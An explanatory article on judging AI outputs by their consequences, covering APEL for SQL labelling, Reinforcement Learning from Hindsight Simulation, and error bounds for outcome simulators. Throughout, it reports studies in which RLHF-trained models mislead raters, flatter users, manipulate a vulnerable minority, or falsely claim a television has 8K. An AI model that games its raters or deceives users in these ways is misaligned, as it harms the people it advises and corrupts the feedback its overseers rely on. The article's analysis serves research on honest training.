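# AI outputs whose consequences cannot be usefully simulated for human raters

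## Judging an AI output by what it leads to

Companies that build AI systems rely on *raters*, people who score or compare AI outputs to help train a model or evaluate a finished one. A rater can judge some outputs, such as a spelling correction, just by reading them. Many others are good or bad because of what happens when somebody acts on them, and a rater who sees only the text has to guess at that. In *simulation-assisted evaluation*, a proposed remedy, a second model (usually a language model) describes what would follow from acting on the output, and the rater reads that description before giving a score. How much this helps seems to depend heavily on the kind of output.

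A model was asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog, and it wrote a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The query collects the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, and returns the names that appear on both lists. It looks right, and *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses it to show that even experts struggle to find such a fault by eye. But when the query is run on a tiny table in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, it returns "Alice". A rater with no professional training can see that this is wrong without knowing SQL, because neither Alice owns both.

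In the other output, the model advised a user to resign after she described a job that makes her miserable. The rater can check the tone and whether the reply dealt with her savings, but cannot try the resignation on a small test case to see what it leads to.

### How ratings become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human ratings to train a language model. Usually, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a number r, so that the difference between two responses' numbers predicts which one raters will prefer. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that raters prefer response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring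 responses more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

This procedure doesn't measure what happened to the person who took the advice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse: the true quality of an output, the rating a person gives it under time pressure, and the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training directly raises the predicted rating, and it improves true quality only to the extent that the two agree.

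*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training on human ratings can make a model more likely to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. In the idealised case, training with strength β multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales the probabilities. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with e^(βr) among the original model's responses. If raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, and the reward model learns that preference, stronger training produces more agreement. The paper contrasts this with rewards from a proof checker or from unit tests, which are small automatic checks on whether a program gives the right result. Bias in those rewards means that somebody specified the check badly, but a learned reward may be biased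 because it accurately reflects what raters like.

OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users in the small pre-launch trial had liked it, and OpenAI launched it although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The company began rolling it back within days. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the click-based reward was probably only part of the cause.

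Experiments with users partly support this. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and pressed it to abandon correct answers. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy first and 59.6% with no special instructions. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying, but the emails they wrote with its feedback were not detectably better or worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model higher for quality and trust, but were less willing to repair a conflict with another person after using it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's advice about 0.9 standard deviations better than a human adviser's, but neither kind of advice changed what people did when their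 choices carried real incentives.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. In the study, 1,500 people worked through a selection of 30 decision tasks, such as allocating a portfolio or dividing money with a stranger. The chatbot they used was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Talking to it still moved people away from those leanings on average, and on tasks with a correct answer it raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. When the experimenters made the chatbot more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Users' approval can therefore rise and fall with how much they benefit. These were short, self-contained choices, though, and it's unclear how far the result applies to advice whose effects arrive months later.

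Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

### Wrong answers that raters approved

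Paid raters who try to be accurate ought to do better than users clicking thumbs up or down. Wen and colleagues tested such raters on outputs from the small models of the time. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own inputs.

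After RLHF, raters' approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs that raters accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers on the reading task, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

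These numbers circulated widely but should be read with caution. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that, on the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, and the model in training saw a version cut so short that about 86–88% of questions were unanswerable. A model can't learn to answer such questions correctly, so it would not be very surprising if it learned to sound convincing instead. When Chandna and colleagues restored the text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The critique also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with a reply in which the original researchers defended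 their design. They argued that real raters lack the time to check long documents and that developers with less computing power often truncate text.

That defence seems weak for the reading task, since a competent developer would try hard to avoid training on unanswerable questions. The reading effect sizes are probably inflated. The programming result is more credible. Truncation affected about a third of the problems, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

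It is also the more instructive result, because these raters could run the code and still misjudged it. Running a program only helps if somebody picks inputs that expose its faults. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Wrong programs from the trained model then passed all of the three to five tests that raters wrote for them.

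### Letting the computer run it

Reading the code is no substitute for seeing its results, even for people who know the language. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) tested 20 SQL-literate participants. Those who used an AI query tool got 46% of answers right, against 64% for those who wrote SQL by hand. With so few people, the gap could be chance (p = 0.08). But the tool's users spent their time checking whether the generated query matched their intent, which is also a rater's job.

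Zhong and colleagues removed that job with a method called APEL. It starts with a question in English and up to sixteen candidate queries from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Candidates that Codex produced more often start with a higher probability. APEL then generates large random databases, keeps one on which the likely candidates' answers differ in an informative way, and deletes records until at most 30 remain. It runs every candidate on this small database and shows the rater the question, the database and up to six different answers. The rater picks the answer that fits.

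Each choice updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If s is a candidate query, i the database and r the rater's choice, then

p(s | r) ∝ p(s) · p(r | s(i)),

where s(i) is the answer that the query returns on that database. Candidates that returned the chosen answer gain weight. The others lose weight but stay in play, because raters make mistakes. The procedure repeats for up to three rounds.

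Eleven university students with no SQL experience labelled 240 questions this way. The databases held about eight records on average, and each student answered fewer than two of these multiple-choice items per question. Individual choices were right 72% of the time, but by pooling them, the method picked the correct query for 75% of the questions. The database experts who originally labelled the set also reached 75%, while Codex's first choice was right for 59%. The students' labels were less accurate than the experts' on easy questions (83% against 93%) and more accurate on hard ones (73% against 63%).

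Two of the researchers used their own tool to set the standard of correctness, changing 61 of the 240 expert labels, so the standard isn't fully independent of the method. However, they kept the original label wherever a question was ambiguous, and the original dataset's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. The candidates included a correct query only 88% of the time, so raters couldn't choose a correct one in the remaining cases. Input-output tests also can't show whether a query is slow or hard to maintain.

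Still, the method succeeds mainly because the computer executes the query, so the rater sees its actual result on that data rather than a prediction. A non-programmer can judge that result because they know what the question meant. Every candidate query runs on the same database, so the rater can compare them all from the same starting point.

### From advice to a valued outcome

The advice to resign offers none of this. Between the text and any result worth judging lies a chain of events, and a simulation would have to reproduce all of it:

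1. The user reads the advice and takes something from it, perhaps not what the model's words meant.
2. She acts. She may resign, or wait, or use the advice as an excuse for a row with her manager.
3. The world and other people respond: employers hire or don't, her partner is supportive or alarmed.
4. An outcome occurs, such as a better job or a year of debt.
5. Someone values that outcome, most naturally the user herself.

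Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, who propose showing raters simulated outcomes before they give feedback, write the same idea as a formula. If a conversation ends at time k, its value to the user is

U = Σ γ^(t−k) · r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N,

up to a constant factor in how they count the discount. Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the user does, θ stands for her preferences, and γ shrinks the weight of later events. The function r is her own valuation of each moment, and has nothing to do with the reward model's score. The text of the advice appears nowhere in the sum. It matters only through what she goes on to do.

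The number N is the *horizon*, the length of time over which consequences count. It's effectively zero for a query but might be five years for a resignation. The verdict on a resignation can depend on the horizon, because the first three months could be miserable and the rest a relief.

*Ground truth* is the real outcome, or an accepted standard, used to check a rating or a simulation. For programs, Wen and colleagues used about 34 tests per problem as ground truth. For the resignation, ground truth would be how her life actually went, which a developer will rarely find out.

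Even then, half of the comparison would be missing, because whether the advice was good depends on the *counterfactual outcome*, what would have happened had she followed different advice. She can't both leave the job and stay in it. Experimenters get round this for groups by randomising. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who talked to the chatbot with others who made the same decisions without it, which gives the average effect of the conversation. But a rater has to judge one reply to one person, and the average doesn't show what any one participant would have done otherwise.

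The link that is hardest to simulate depends on the kind of output. For medical guidance, it is probably how the patient reads the guidance and acts on it. Doctors know a good deal about how a common infection progresses, but much less about whether a frightened patient will mention the symptom that matters or go to hospital when told to. For long-term personal advice, the outcome is hard to simulate because it takes years to arrive, and its value is hard to judge because the person may want different things by then.

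The outcomes of legal guidance are hard to simulate for another reason. A dispute may end in a private settlement, or the client may quietly drop it, leaving little on record to check a simulation against. In strategic and social decisions, the outcome depends on how other people respond. A rival who sees a price cut can make one too, so a simulation has to predict the rival's behavior as well as the user's. The outcome of a research proposal depends on how the physical world responds, which nobody can predict with confidence. If a model could reliably predict an experiment's result, there would be much less reason to run it.

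## Rating with simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), uses simulated outcomes of advice instead of waiting for real ones. In an early version of the work, listed under the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, they argued that simply delaying feedback until the consequences are visible would make RLHF less likely to go wrong. But waiting is slow, and a developer would have to let people follow bad advice to collect ratings of it. They published RLHS in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

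RLHS changes one step of ordinary RLHF and can leave the rest of the training as it was. Normally a rater gives *foresight feedback*, a rating based on the rater's own prediction because the outcome isn't known yet. In RLHS the rater gives *hindsight feedback*, a rating made after seeing a real or simulated outcome. The model that supplies simulated outcomes is the *outcome simulator*, which the researchers call a world model.

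One of their test conversations shows the problem this is meant to fix. A simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The store's chatbot has listings showing that option A ($1,860) and option C ($1,438) have 8K, but the listing for option B ($1,010) doesn't give a resolution. A chatbot trained on foresight feedback claimed that B had 8K and recommended it as the most affordable choice, and the customer bought it. The same model trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

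### Why the false claim stops paying

Suppose that the conversation ends at time k. The user is then in some state of mind z, which includes her beliefs, mood and attention. The world is in some state s, which includes whether the television really has 8K. What follows is a trajectory τ, made up of the states of the world, what she observes and what she does over the next N steps. Its value to her is U(τ; θ), the discounted sum from the previous section. Because many trajectories can follow from the same starting point, Liang and colleagues work with the average:

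EU(s, z) = the expected value of U(τ; θ), given s and z.

Her state of mind belongs in this formula because it determines what she does next. For example, if she is convinced that a television has 8K, she buys it.

A rater who has only read the conversation doesn't know s and has to rely on a belief about it. The *foresight value* is

V_foresight(z) = the average of EU(s, z) when s follows b(s | z),

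where b(s | z) is the probability that a person in state of mind z gives to each state of the world. RLHS replaces that belief with the outcome simulator's. The *expected hindsight value* is

V_hindsight(z) = the average of EU(s, z) when s follows P(s | w),

where w is the information that the simulator works from. In the foresight value, z has two effects: it changes what the user does, and it changes how good the rater expects the result to be. In the hindsight value, it affects only what the user does.

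As a series of premises, the argument runs:

1. A rater who doesn't know the outcome has to predict it, and the prediction depends on what the rater believes after the conversation.
2. The chatbot's words shape those beliefs.
3. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not the outcome improves.
4. An outcome simulator can work without seeing the conversation. It needs to know what the user did, but not what the chatbot told her.
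5. A rater who sees the simulated outcome no longer has to predict it.
6. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by making the rater more hopeful. It can raise its score only by changing what the user does.

The researchers add that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot can't make them larger.

In an example with invented numbers, a purchase is worth 1 if the television has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, leaving the store is worth 0, and 20% of televisions with no listed resolution have 8K. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer leaves and the value is 0. If it claims that the television has 8K, she is 95% sure, buys it, and expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the true expected value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. Foresight feedback therefore rewards the claim, while accurate hindsight feedback punishes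 it. A simulator that wrongly puts the chance of 8K at 40% gives −0.20, which still punishes the claim, but one that puts it at 60% gives +0.20, which rewards it.

The argument shows only that simulated hindsight removes the chatbot's incentive to inflate the rater's expectations. The chatbot can still learn to push people towards whatever the simulator wrongly favours. The last premise also allows some deception. A false claim that leads the customer to a good purchase scores as well as a true claim that leads her to the same purchase, because the formula counts only what she does and what results.

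The procedure also differs from the formula because the rater considers both the simulated outcome and the earlier conversation. A charming conversation could therefore still raise a rating, though probably by less than before. The argument assumes, too, that people judge advice fairly once they have seen its outcome, but seeing outcomes brings its own biases.

RLHS addresses a problem in which a rater may have read every word of an AI system's output and still predict the result wrongly, so showing raters more of the model's work would not be enough. This differs from another well-known problem, in which a rater can't see everything the system did and the system learns to hide its failures.

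### How long the simulation has to run

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and the rater can't take account of anything that happens later. Liang and colleagues give an upper limit on the error this causes. Take two chatbots and compare the utility that users get from each. Let r_max and r_min be the best and worst values that a single step can have. The difference measured over N steps then lies within

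γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the difference over an unlimited future. In any one later step, the two chatbots' results can differ by at most r_max − r_min. Discounting multiplies this by γ^(N+1) for the earliest step left out, by γ^(N+2) for the next, and so on. The formula is the sum of that series.

If no steps counted, the error could be as large as (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), the largest possible difference. A simulation therefore leaves a share of γ^(N+1) of this maximum uncounted. With N = 10, that share is about 31% at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. Getting it below 5% takes 28 steps at γ = 0.9 and 298 at γ = 0.99.

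Suppose the value of each step ranges from −1 to 1. At γ = 0.9 and N = 10, the bound is 6.3, and the largest possible difference is 20. If one chatbot leads by 7 in an accurate simulation, it is better, whatever happens afterwards. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 179, but the simulated steps can't produce a lead of more than about 21, so no simulated result could guarantee which chatbot is better. These are worst cases. If the two futures soon become similar, the simulation misses much less of the difference between them.

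How long this is depends on the length of a step. For the woman deciding whether to resign, a step might be a month. With γ = 0.99, she cares about next month almost as much as this one, and 298 steps is nearly 25 years of simulated life. With γ = 0.9, 28 months would be enough, but an event a year away would count for only 28% as much as the same event today. Few people would want an adviser to discount their careers that steeply.

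Liang and colleagues extend the result to raters who choose between two outputs. They assume these choices follow the Bradley–Terry form, with the outcomes' utilities as scores. As N grows, the rater's choices approach those of someone who could see the whole future. They treat ordinary RLHF as the case where N = 0.

The bound covers only the error from stopping too early. The proof cuts off the true expected utility after N steps, so it doesn't account for the simulator's mistakes within those steps. Simulating more steps shrinks the bound but gives the simulator more chances to go wrong, so the theory supports long hindsight more clearly when the outcomes are real than when they are simulated.

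### Training on simulated customers

In the experiments, a chatbot advises a customer who is shopping, choosing a restaurant or choosing an online course. The shopping setting has ten kinds of product, from televisions to refrigerators, and the customer chooses among three items. Each item has a price and eight attributes. The chatbot can usually see the attributes, but the customer can't. In some scenarios the customer can't see the prices either, and in some the customer also wants to pay as little as possible.

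Llama-3.1-70B, a fairly large open language model from 2024, did all the rating during training in place of humans. It acted as a *user simulator*, a model that plays the person who receives the output. At each of two stores, it talked to the chatbot, reasoned about what to do, and chose one of the three items or nothing. It then picked the store whose service it preferred. In the foresight condition it picked right after making its decisions, and in the hindsight condition it learned the outcomes first. Each chatbot was trained on 10,000 of these comparisons, and the test set was 1,200 further scenarios.

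True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if they buy an item without the required feature, and 1 if they buy an item with it. If the customer also cares about price, an item with the feature instead scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. For the televisions above, C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

The results below are for Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, trained with PPO, a standard method for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

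| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Hindsight with full information ("oracle") | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Foresight training left the simulated customers almost perfectly satisfied, but their purchases scored −0.71 on average. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. On average, they would have done better by leaving the store immediately, which scores 0.

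By the same standard, the hindsight results are modest. Following the chatbot's advice beat buying nothing by only 0.12 to 0.24. Even a perfect chatbot would have averaged less than 1, because in some scenarios no item met the requirement, but this one could probably have done a good deal better. The large improvement came mainly from the chatbot no longer misleading people.

Liang and colleagues also tried DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With DPO, foresight training gave a utility of −0.51, and hindsight from the 70B simulator again gave 0.18. Foresight feedback did significantly more damage with PPO. That fits the idea that optimising a faulty reward harder does more harm, though comparing two training methods isn't enough to establish it. Hindsight also did better than foresight in the restaurant and course settings.

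The result most relevant to the claim about inaccurate simulators is the one where the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes. This smaller model was less accurate, but the chatbot still ended up with positive utility. So a developer might not need a simulator much stronger than the model in training, at least for outcomes this simple.

Some of the effect carried over to tasks unrelated to shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect fabricated information in text, Llama-3-8b judged 57% of question-answering items correctly before this training, 50% after foresight training (about what guessing would give) and 58% after hindsight training. For summaries, the figures were 58%, 51% and 60%. On a privacy test, the model refused 62% of sensitive requests before training, 58% after foresight training and 71% after hindsight training. A test of whether the model shifts its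 answers to suit a user's stated preferences showed only small differences (68.5%, 70.0% and 66.7% in the same order, where lower is better). Overall, foresight training seems to have made the model somewhat less reliable, while hindsight training brought small gains.

### Two hundred shoppers

When one language model plays the customer, supplies the outcome and gives the rating, the rating might reflect only the model's own assumptions. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online to test the finished chatbots. They drew ten shopping scenarios from the test set and, for each, assigned ten people to a chatbot trained with foresight and ten to one trained with hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8b trained with DPO.

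Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price before deciding. They rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, 3.74 with foresight training and 3.69 with hindsight training. After people learned the outcomes, the foresight-trained chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight-trained chatbot's was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the foresight-trained chatbot and 0.43 for the hindsight-trained one, and their regret rates, based on returns, were 0.64 and 0.23. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but there was no detectable correlation for the foresight-trained one, so a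 developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no warning of its low utility.

The researchers report tiny p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility. These probably overstate how much can be learned from the study about the chatbots in general. The replies were written in advance, so people in the same scenario who asked a chatbot the same thing got the same text, and there were only ten scenarios for 200 shoppers. Liang and colleagues also found that the rate of false statements across these scenarios was 80% after foresight training and 0% after hindsight training. Even over ten scenarios, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. But it means that the study mostly measured the effect of believing a false statement about a product, which is unsurprisingly bad. The participants were also playing a part, since the requirement wasn't their own and they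 didn't receive a television.

In another study, the researchers checked whether the simulated customer behaves like real customers. Thirty people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the majority's preferred store matched the language model's choice in all ten. The model's actions matched people's in 95% of cases. These results are encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would not be very surprising even if the true rate of agreement were only about 75%.

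The participants who gave second ratings had learned the true outcome, taken from the product's listed attributes, and their ratings weren't used for training. A language model gave the ratings that trained the chatbots. The two studies therefore show that real outcomes change people's ratings a great deal, and that hindsight feedback from a language model can train a more honest chatbot. Neither study tested whether people rate more accurately after reading a simulated outcome than after reading only the conversation.

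### Outcomes that were already in a table

It is hard to tell how much the outcome simulator had to predict. In January 2025, Liang and colleagues wrote that after the customer's decision "the system provides ground truth information about the outcome". In June 2025, they described this step as a simulation by the world model. Yet the results they credited to the 70B simulator in June are identical to those from January, including the margins of error.

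According to the June appendices, a program generated the facts by picking a product and a price tier, then giving each of the eight attributes a positive, negative or unspecified description. That allows 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations per product. The appendices include the language model's prompts for choosing an item, rating the service and comparing two stores, but no prompt for the outcome simulator, so a reader can't tell whether the simulator looked up the attribute or guessed it.

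The simulator probably had access to the attributes in some form, such as which television had 8K, because without that information it could hardly have trained a chatbot to recommend the right one. The smaller model's lower accuracy suggests, though, that the task involved more than copying a fact. Either way, the true outcome was already in a table before the conversation began, and it followed directly from the purchase. RLHS as tested is therefore closer to looking up an answer in a small database than to predicting how a resignation turns out.

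This also makes the independence the argument requires very easy to achieve, because nothing a chatbot says can change a television's resolution. Advice to resign, however, could change how the user talks to her manager, which could affect her reference and therefore whether another employer hires her. A simulator would have to follow these effects of the advice without being biased by the adviser's optimism about them. The experiments don't test whether a simulator can do this, or test the horizons of tens or hundreds of steps that the bound requires.

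Even in the shop, training with hindsight failed in one case. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, and the listing for C ($584) had no information about the racks. The foresight-trained chatbot claimed that C had them, and the customer bought it. The hindsight-trained chatbot told the customer that A was the only suitable option, and the customer bought A, paying $180 more than B cost.

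Hindsight feedback would not catch this, because the customer would find that the racks adjust, as promised, and would have no reason to complain. She would see the fault only by comparing her purchase with the cheaper dishwasher she could have had. Liang and colleagues trace the failure to what they call partial hindsight, in which the rater learns about the purchased item but not the others. Their "oracle" condition supplies fuller information, which may be why it reached a utility of 0.24 rather than 0.18. In a shop, a developer can get that information by reading two more rows of the table. For most advice, it would take another simulation for every option the user passed over.

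The researchers acknowledge that many real situations are harder than their tests. When events unfold in several stages over a long period, they write, a simple query to the simulator may not capture the causes at work. They suggest simulations that adapt to the context and to the user's later actions, and simulators tailored to individual people, since users can value the same outcome differently.

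They also expect RLHS to work better as AI models improve, because a more capable simulator gives raters a sounder basis for their feedback. They think the simulator must be capable but "not necessarily aligned". That seems reasonable for a television's resolution, which anyone can check. For outcomes that nobody can check, the claim depends on keeping the simulator's errors independent of the model in training, which may be difficult if one model does both jobs.

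## When a simulated outcome helps a rater and when it misleads

The shopping experiments left open whether people rate AI outputs more accurately after reading a simulated outcome. To test this, a developer first has to define an improvement. Suppose a user would be better off following output A than output B. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater prefers A after reading only the two outputs, and p₁ the probability after also reading a simulated outcome for each. The simulation is *useful* for a class of cases if p₁ is higher than p₀ on average across that class.

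This definition compares the simulation with an unaided rater, which is usually a harder test than comparing it with a coin toss. If a simulation favours the better output 70% of the time, following it would make a rater who is right 55% of the time more accurate, but would make one who is right 85% of the time less accurate. How confident or well informed the raters feel makes no difference. Because the definition counts every mistake equally, a developer might weight each comparison by how much the user stands to lose from the wrong choice.

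### Why a poor prediction can still rank well

*Fidelity* is how closely simulated outcomes match real ones. *Ranking accuracy* is how often the simulation ranks the truly better of two outputs first. A simulator that overestimates everyone's happiness by the same amount has low fidelity but perfect ranking accuracy.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, compare several standards for simulators. The strictest requires the right probability for every sequence of events. A looser one requires only the right value for every *policy*, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. To show why the strictest standard can waste effort, they imagine an environment with a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static gets the sequences of events badly wrong but still gives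 every policy its correct value, because the static affects nothing that anyone cares about. The loosest standard requires only the right value for the best policy, and they consider it too weak. A simulator could meet it and still be wildly wrong about every other option, so it would not help a rater choose between two mediocre pieces of advice.

A simple model shows how much error a ranking can tolerate. Suppose that A's true utility exceeds B's by d. The simulator estimates each output's utility with a random error, normally distributed with standard deviation s, and it also favours B by a fixed amount b. If the two random errors are independent, the probability that the simulator ranks A first is

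Φ((d − b) / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The √2 is there because the comparison contains two errors. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, √(2(1 − ρ)) takes its place. With a true difference of d = 1, the model gives these results:

| Error spread s | Bias b | Correlation ρ | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 59% |
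| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 77% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 24% |

With s = 3 and a correlation of 0.9, each estimate is typically off by about three times the true difference, but the simulator ranks the outputs as well as one with a third of the error. Most of the error is common to both estimates, so it cancels when the rater compares them. This happens when both simulations share a mistaken assumption. For example, if a rater is comparing advice to resign in June with advice to resign in September, and the simulator overestimates the strength of the job market, both predictions will be too favorable by about the same amount.

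If the rater compares advice to resign with advice to stay, the same optimism inflates only one prediction and becomes part of b. Simulated outcomes are therefore likely to be most reliable for choosing between versions of one plan, and less reliable for choosing between very different plans, where the user often has more at stake. Starting both simulations from the same facts, as APEL does when it runs every query on one database, should help make the errors more alike.

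Bias is more dangerous than random error. With b = 2 and s = 1, the simulator is wrong about three times in four, because its bias toward the worse output is larger than the true difference. If each run's error is independent, averaging nine runs cuts s from 1 to 1/3, which lowers ranking accuracy from 24% to 2%. Without the bias, the same averaging would raise accuracy from 76% to 98%. A rater who sees nine simulations agree can't tell from that whether the simulator is biased.

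A simulator's usefulness depends on the rater's own judgement as well as on how accurately the simulator ranks outputs. Suppose a rater's unaided estimates have an error spread of 1, which makes her right 76% of the time. An unbiased simulator's estimates have an error spread of 3, and its errors are independent of hers. Her accuracy drops to 59% if she adopts the simulator's ranking and to 67% if she averages the two estimates. It rises to 77% if she gives the simulator a tenth of the weight, so the weaker simulator can help slightly, but only if she knows to rely on it very little.

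Experiments with other kinds of AI help suggest that people find this weighting hard. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters used an AI assistant to judge whether sentences were factually correct. On sentences where the model was not very confident, raters were only about 84–86% accurate even when the assistant was right and they could see its verdict and reasoning. Showing them a debate or a list of search results did not improve their accuracy over having no help.

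*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed participants a model's two candidate answers to each of 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance (p = 0.21). It is mildly reassuring that participants weren't worse off on average even where the model was wrong. But two candidate answers probably leave a person more room to disagree than a single simulated outcome does.

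### Errors that build up

Simulating the consequences of advice can take many steps, and a mistake at one step can make every later step irrelevant. If a simulator is right 98% of the time at each step, and its mistakes are independent, about 82% of ten-step simulations and 13% of hundred-step simulations contain no mistake.

This conflicts with the need for a long horizon. At the same accuracy, 57% of simulations would run without a mistake for the 28 steps that the 5% limit required at γ = 0.9, but only about 1 in 400 would do so for the 298 steps required at γ = 0.99.

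A standard result in reinforcement learning, the *simulation lemma* of Kearns and Singh (2002), limits how much such mistakes can matter. It bounds the gap between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the tightest possible version. Let each step be worth between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state. If the simulator knows what each state is worth, the gap is at most

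1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The proof tracks how much the simulated and real futures overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)^t remains after t steps. With δ = 0.02, this is the same calculation that gave 82% for 10 steps and 13% for 100.

With δ = 0.02, a policy's simulated value can be wrong by up to 1.5 out of a maximum of 10 at γ = 0.9, and by up to 66 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. The original lemma gives limits of 1.8 and 198, and the second is useless because no value can be wrong by more than 100. The original limit grows roughly with the square of the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ). According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this growth is why some researchers run their learned simulators for fewer than ten steps at a time.

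These are worst cases. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound can't be improved by describing a world that always stays in a good state and a simulator that sometimes drops into a bad state and never leaves it. Some mistakes about a resignation would last in the same way, such as wrongly predicting that the user loses her home, but many others would fade. If the simulator predicts that she is hired in March and she is actually hired in May, the simulated and real outcomes may look much the same a year later.

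A longer simulation can rank options more accurately than a short one. Suppose one job is better than another by 1 every month, and the simulator makes independent errors about each job each month, with a standard deviation of 3. Over one month, it ranks the jobs correctly 59% of the time. Over ten months, the true difference grows to 10, but the standard deviation of each job's total error grows to only about 9.5 because the errors partly cancel, so accuracy rises to 77%. Long simulations go wrong mainly when an error changes which situation comes next.

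### Choosing the output that looks best

In training, a developer uses the simulator to find high-scoring outputs. An output can score highly because it is good, or because the simulator happens to overrate it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

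Suppose three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate then turns out 0.85 worse than estimated on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, but it still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. The original article reported this shortfall as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

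A simulator with random errors tends to overstate the value of the output it ranks highest, and the overstatement grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. Suppose a model writes 100 outputs whose true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3. The output with the highest simulated utility will look about 7.9 better than the average output but will be only about 0.8 better. A perfect simulator would have found one about 2.5 better. Choosing the top-ranked output is still better than choosing at random, but about nine-tenths of its apparent advantage is error.

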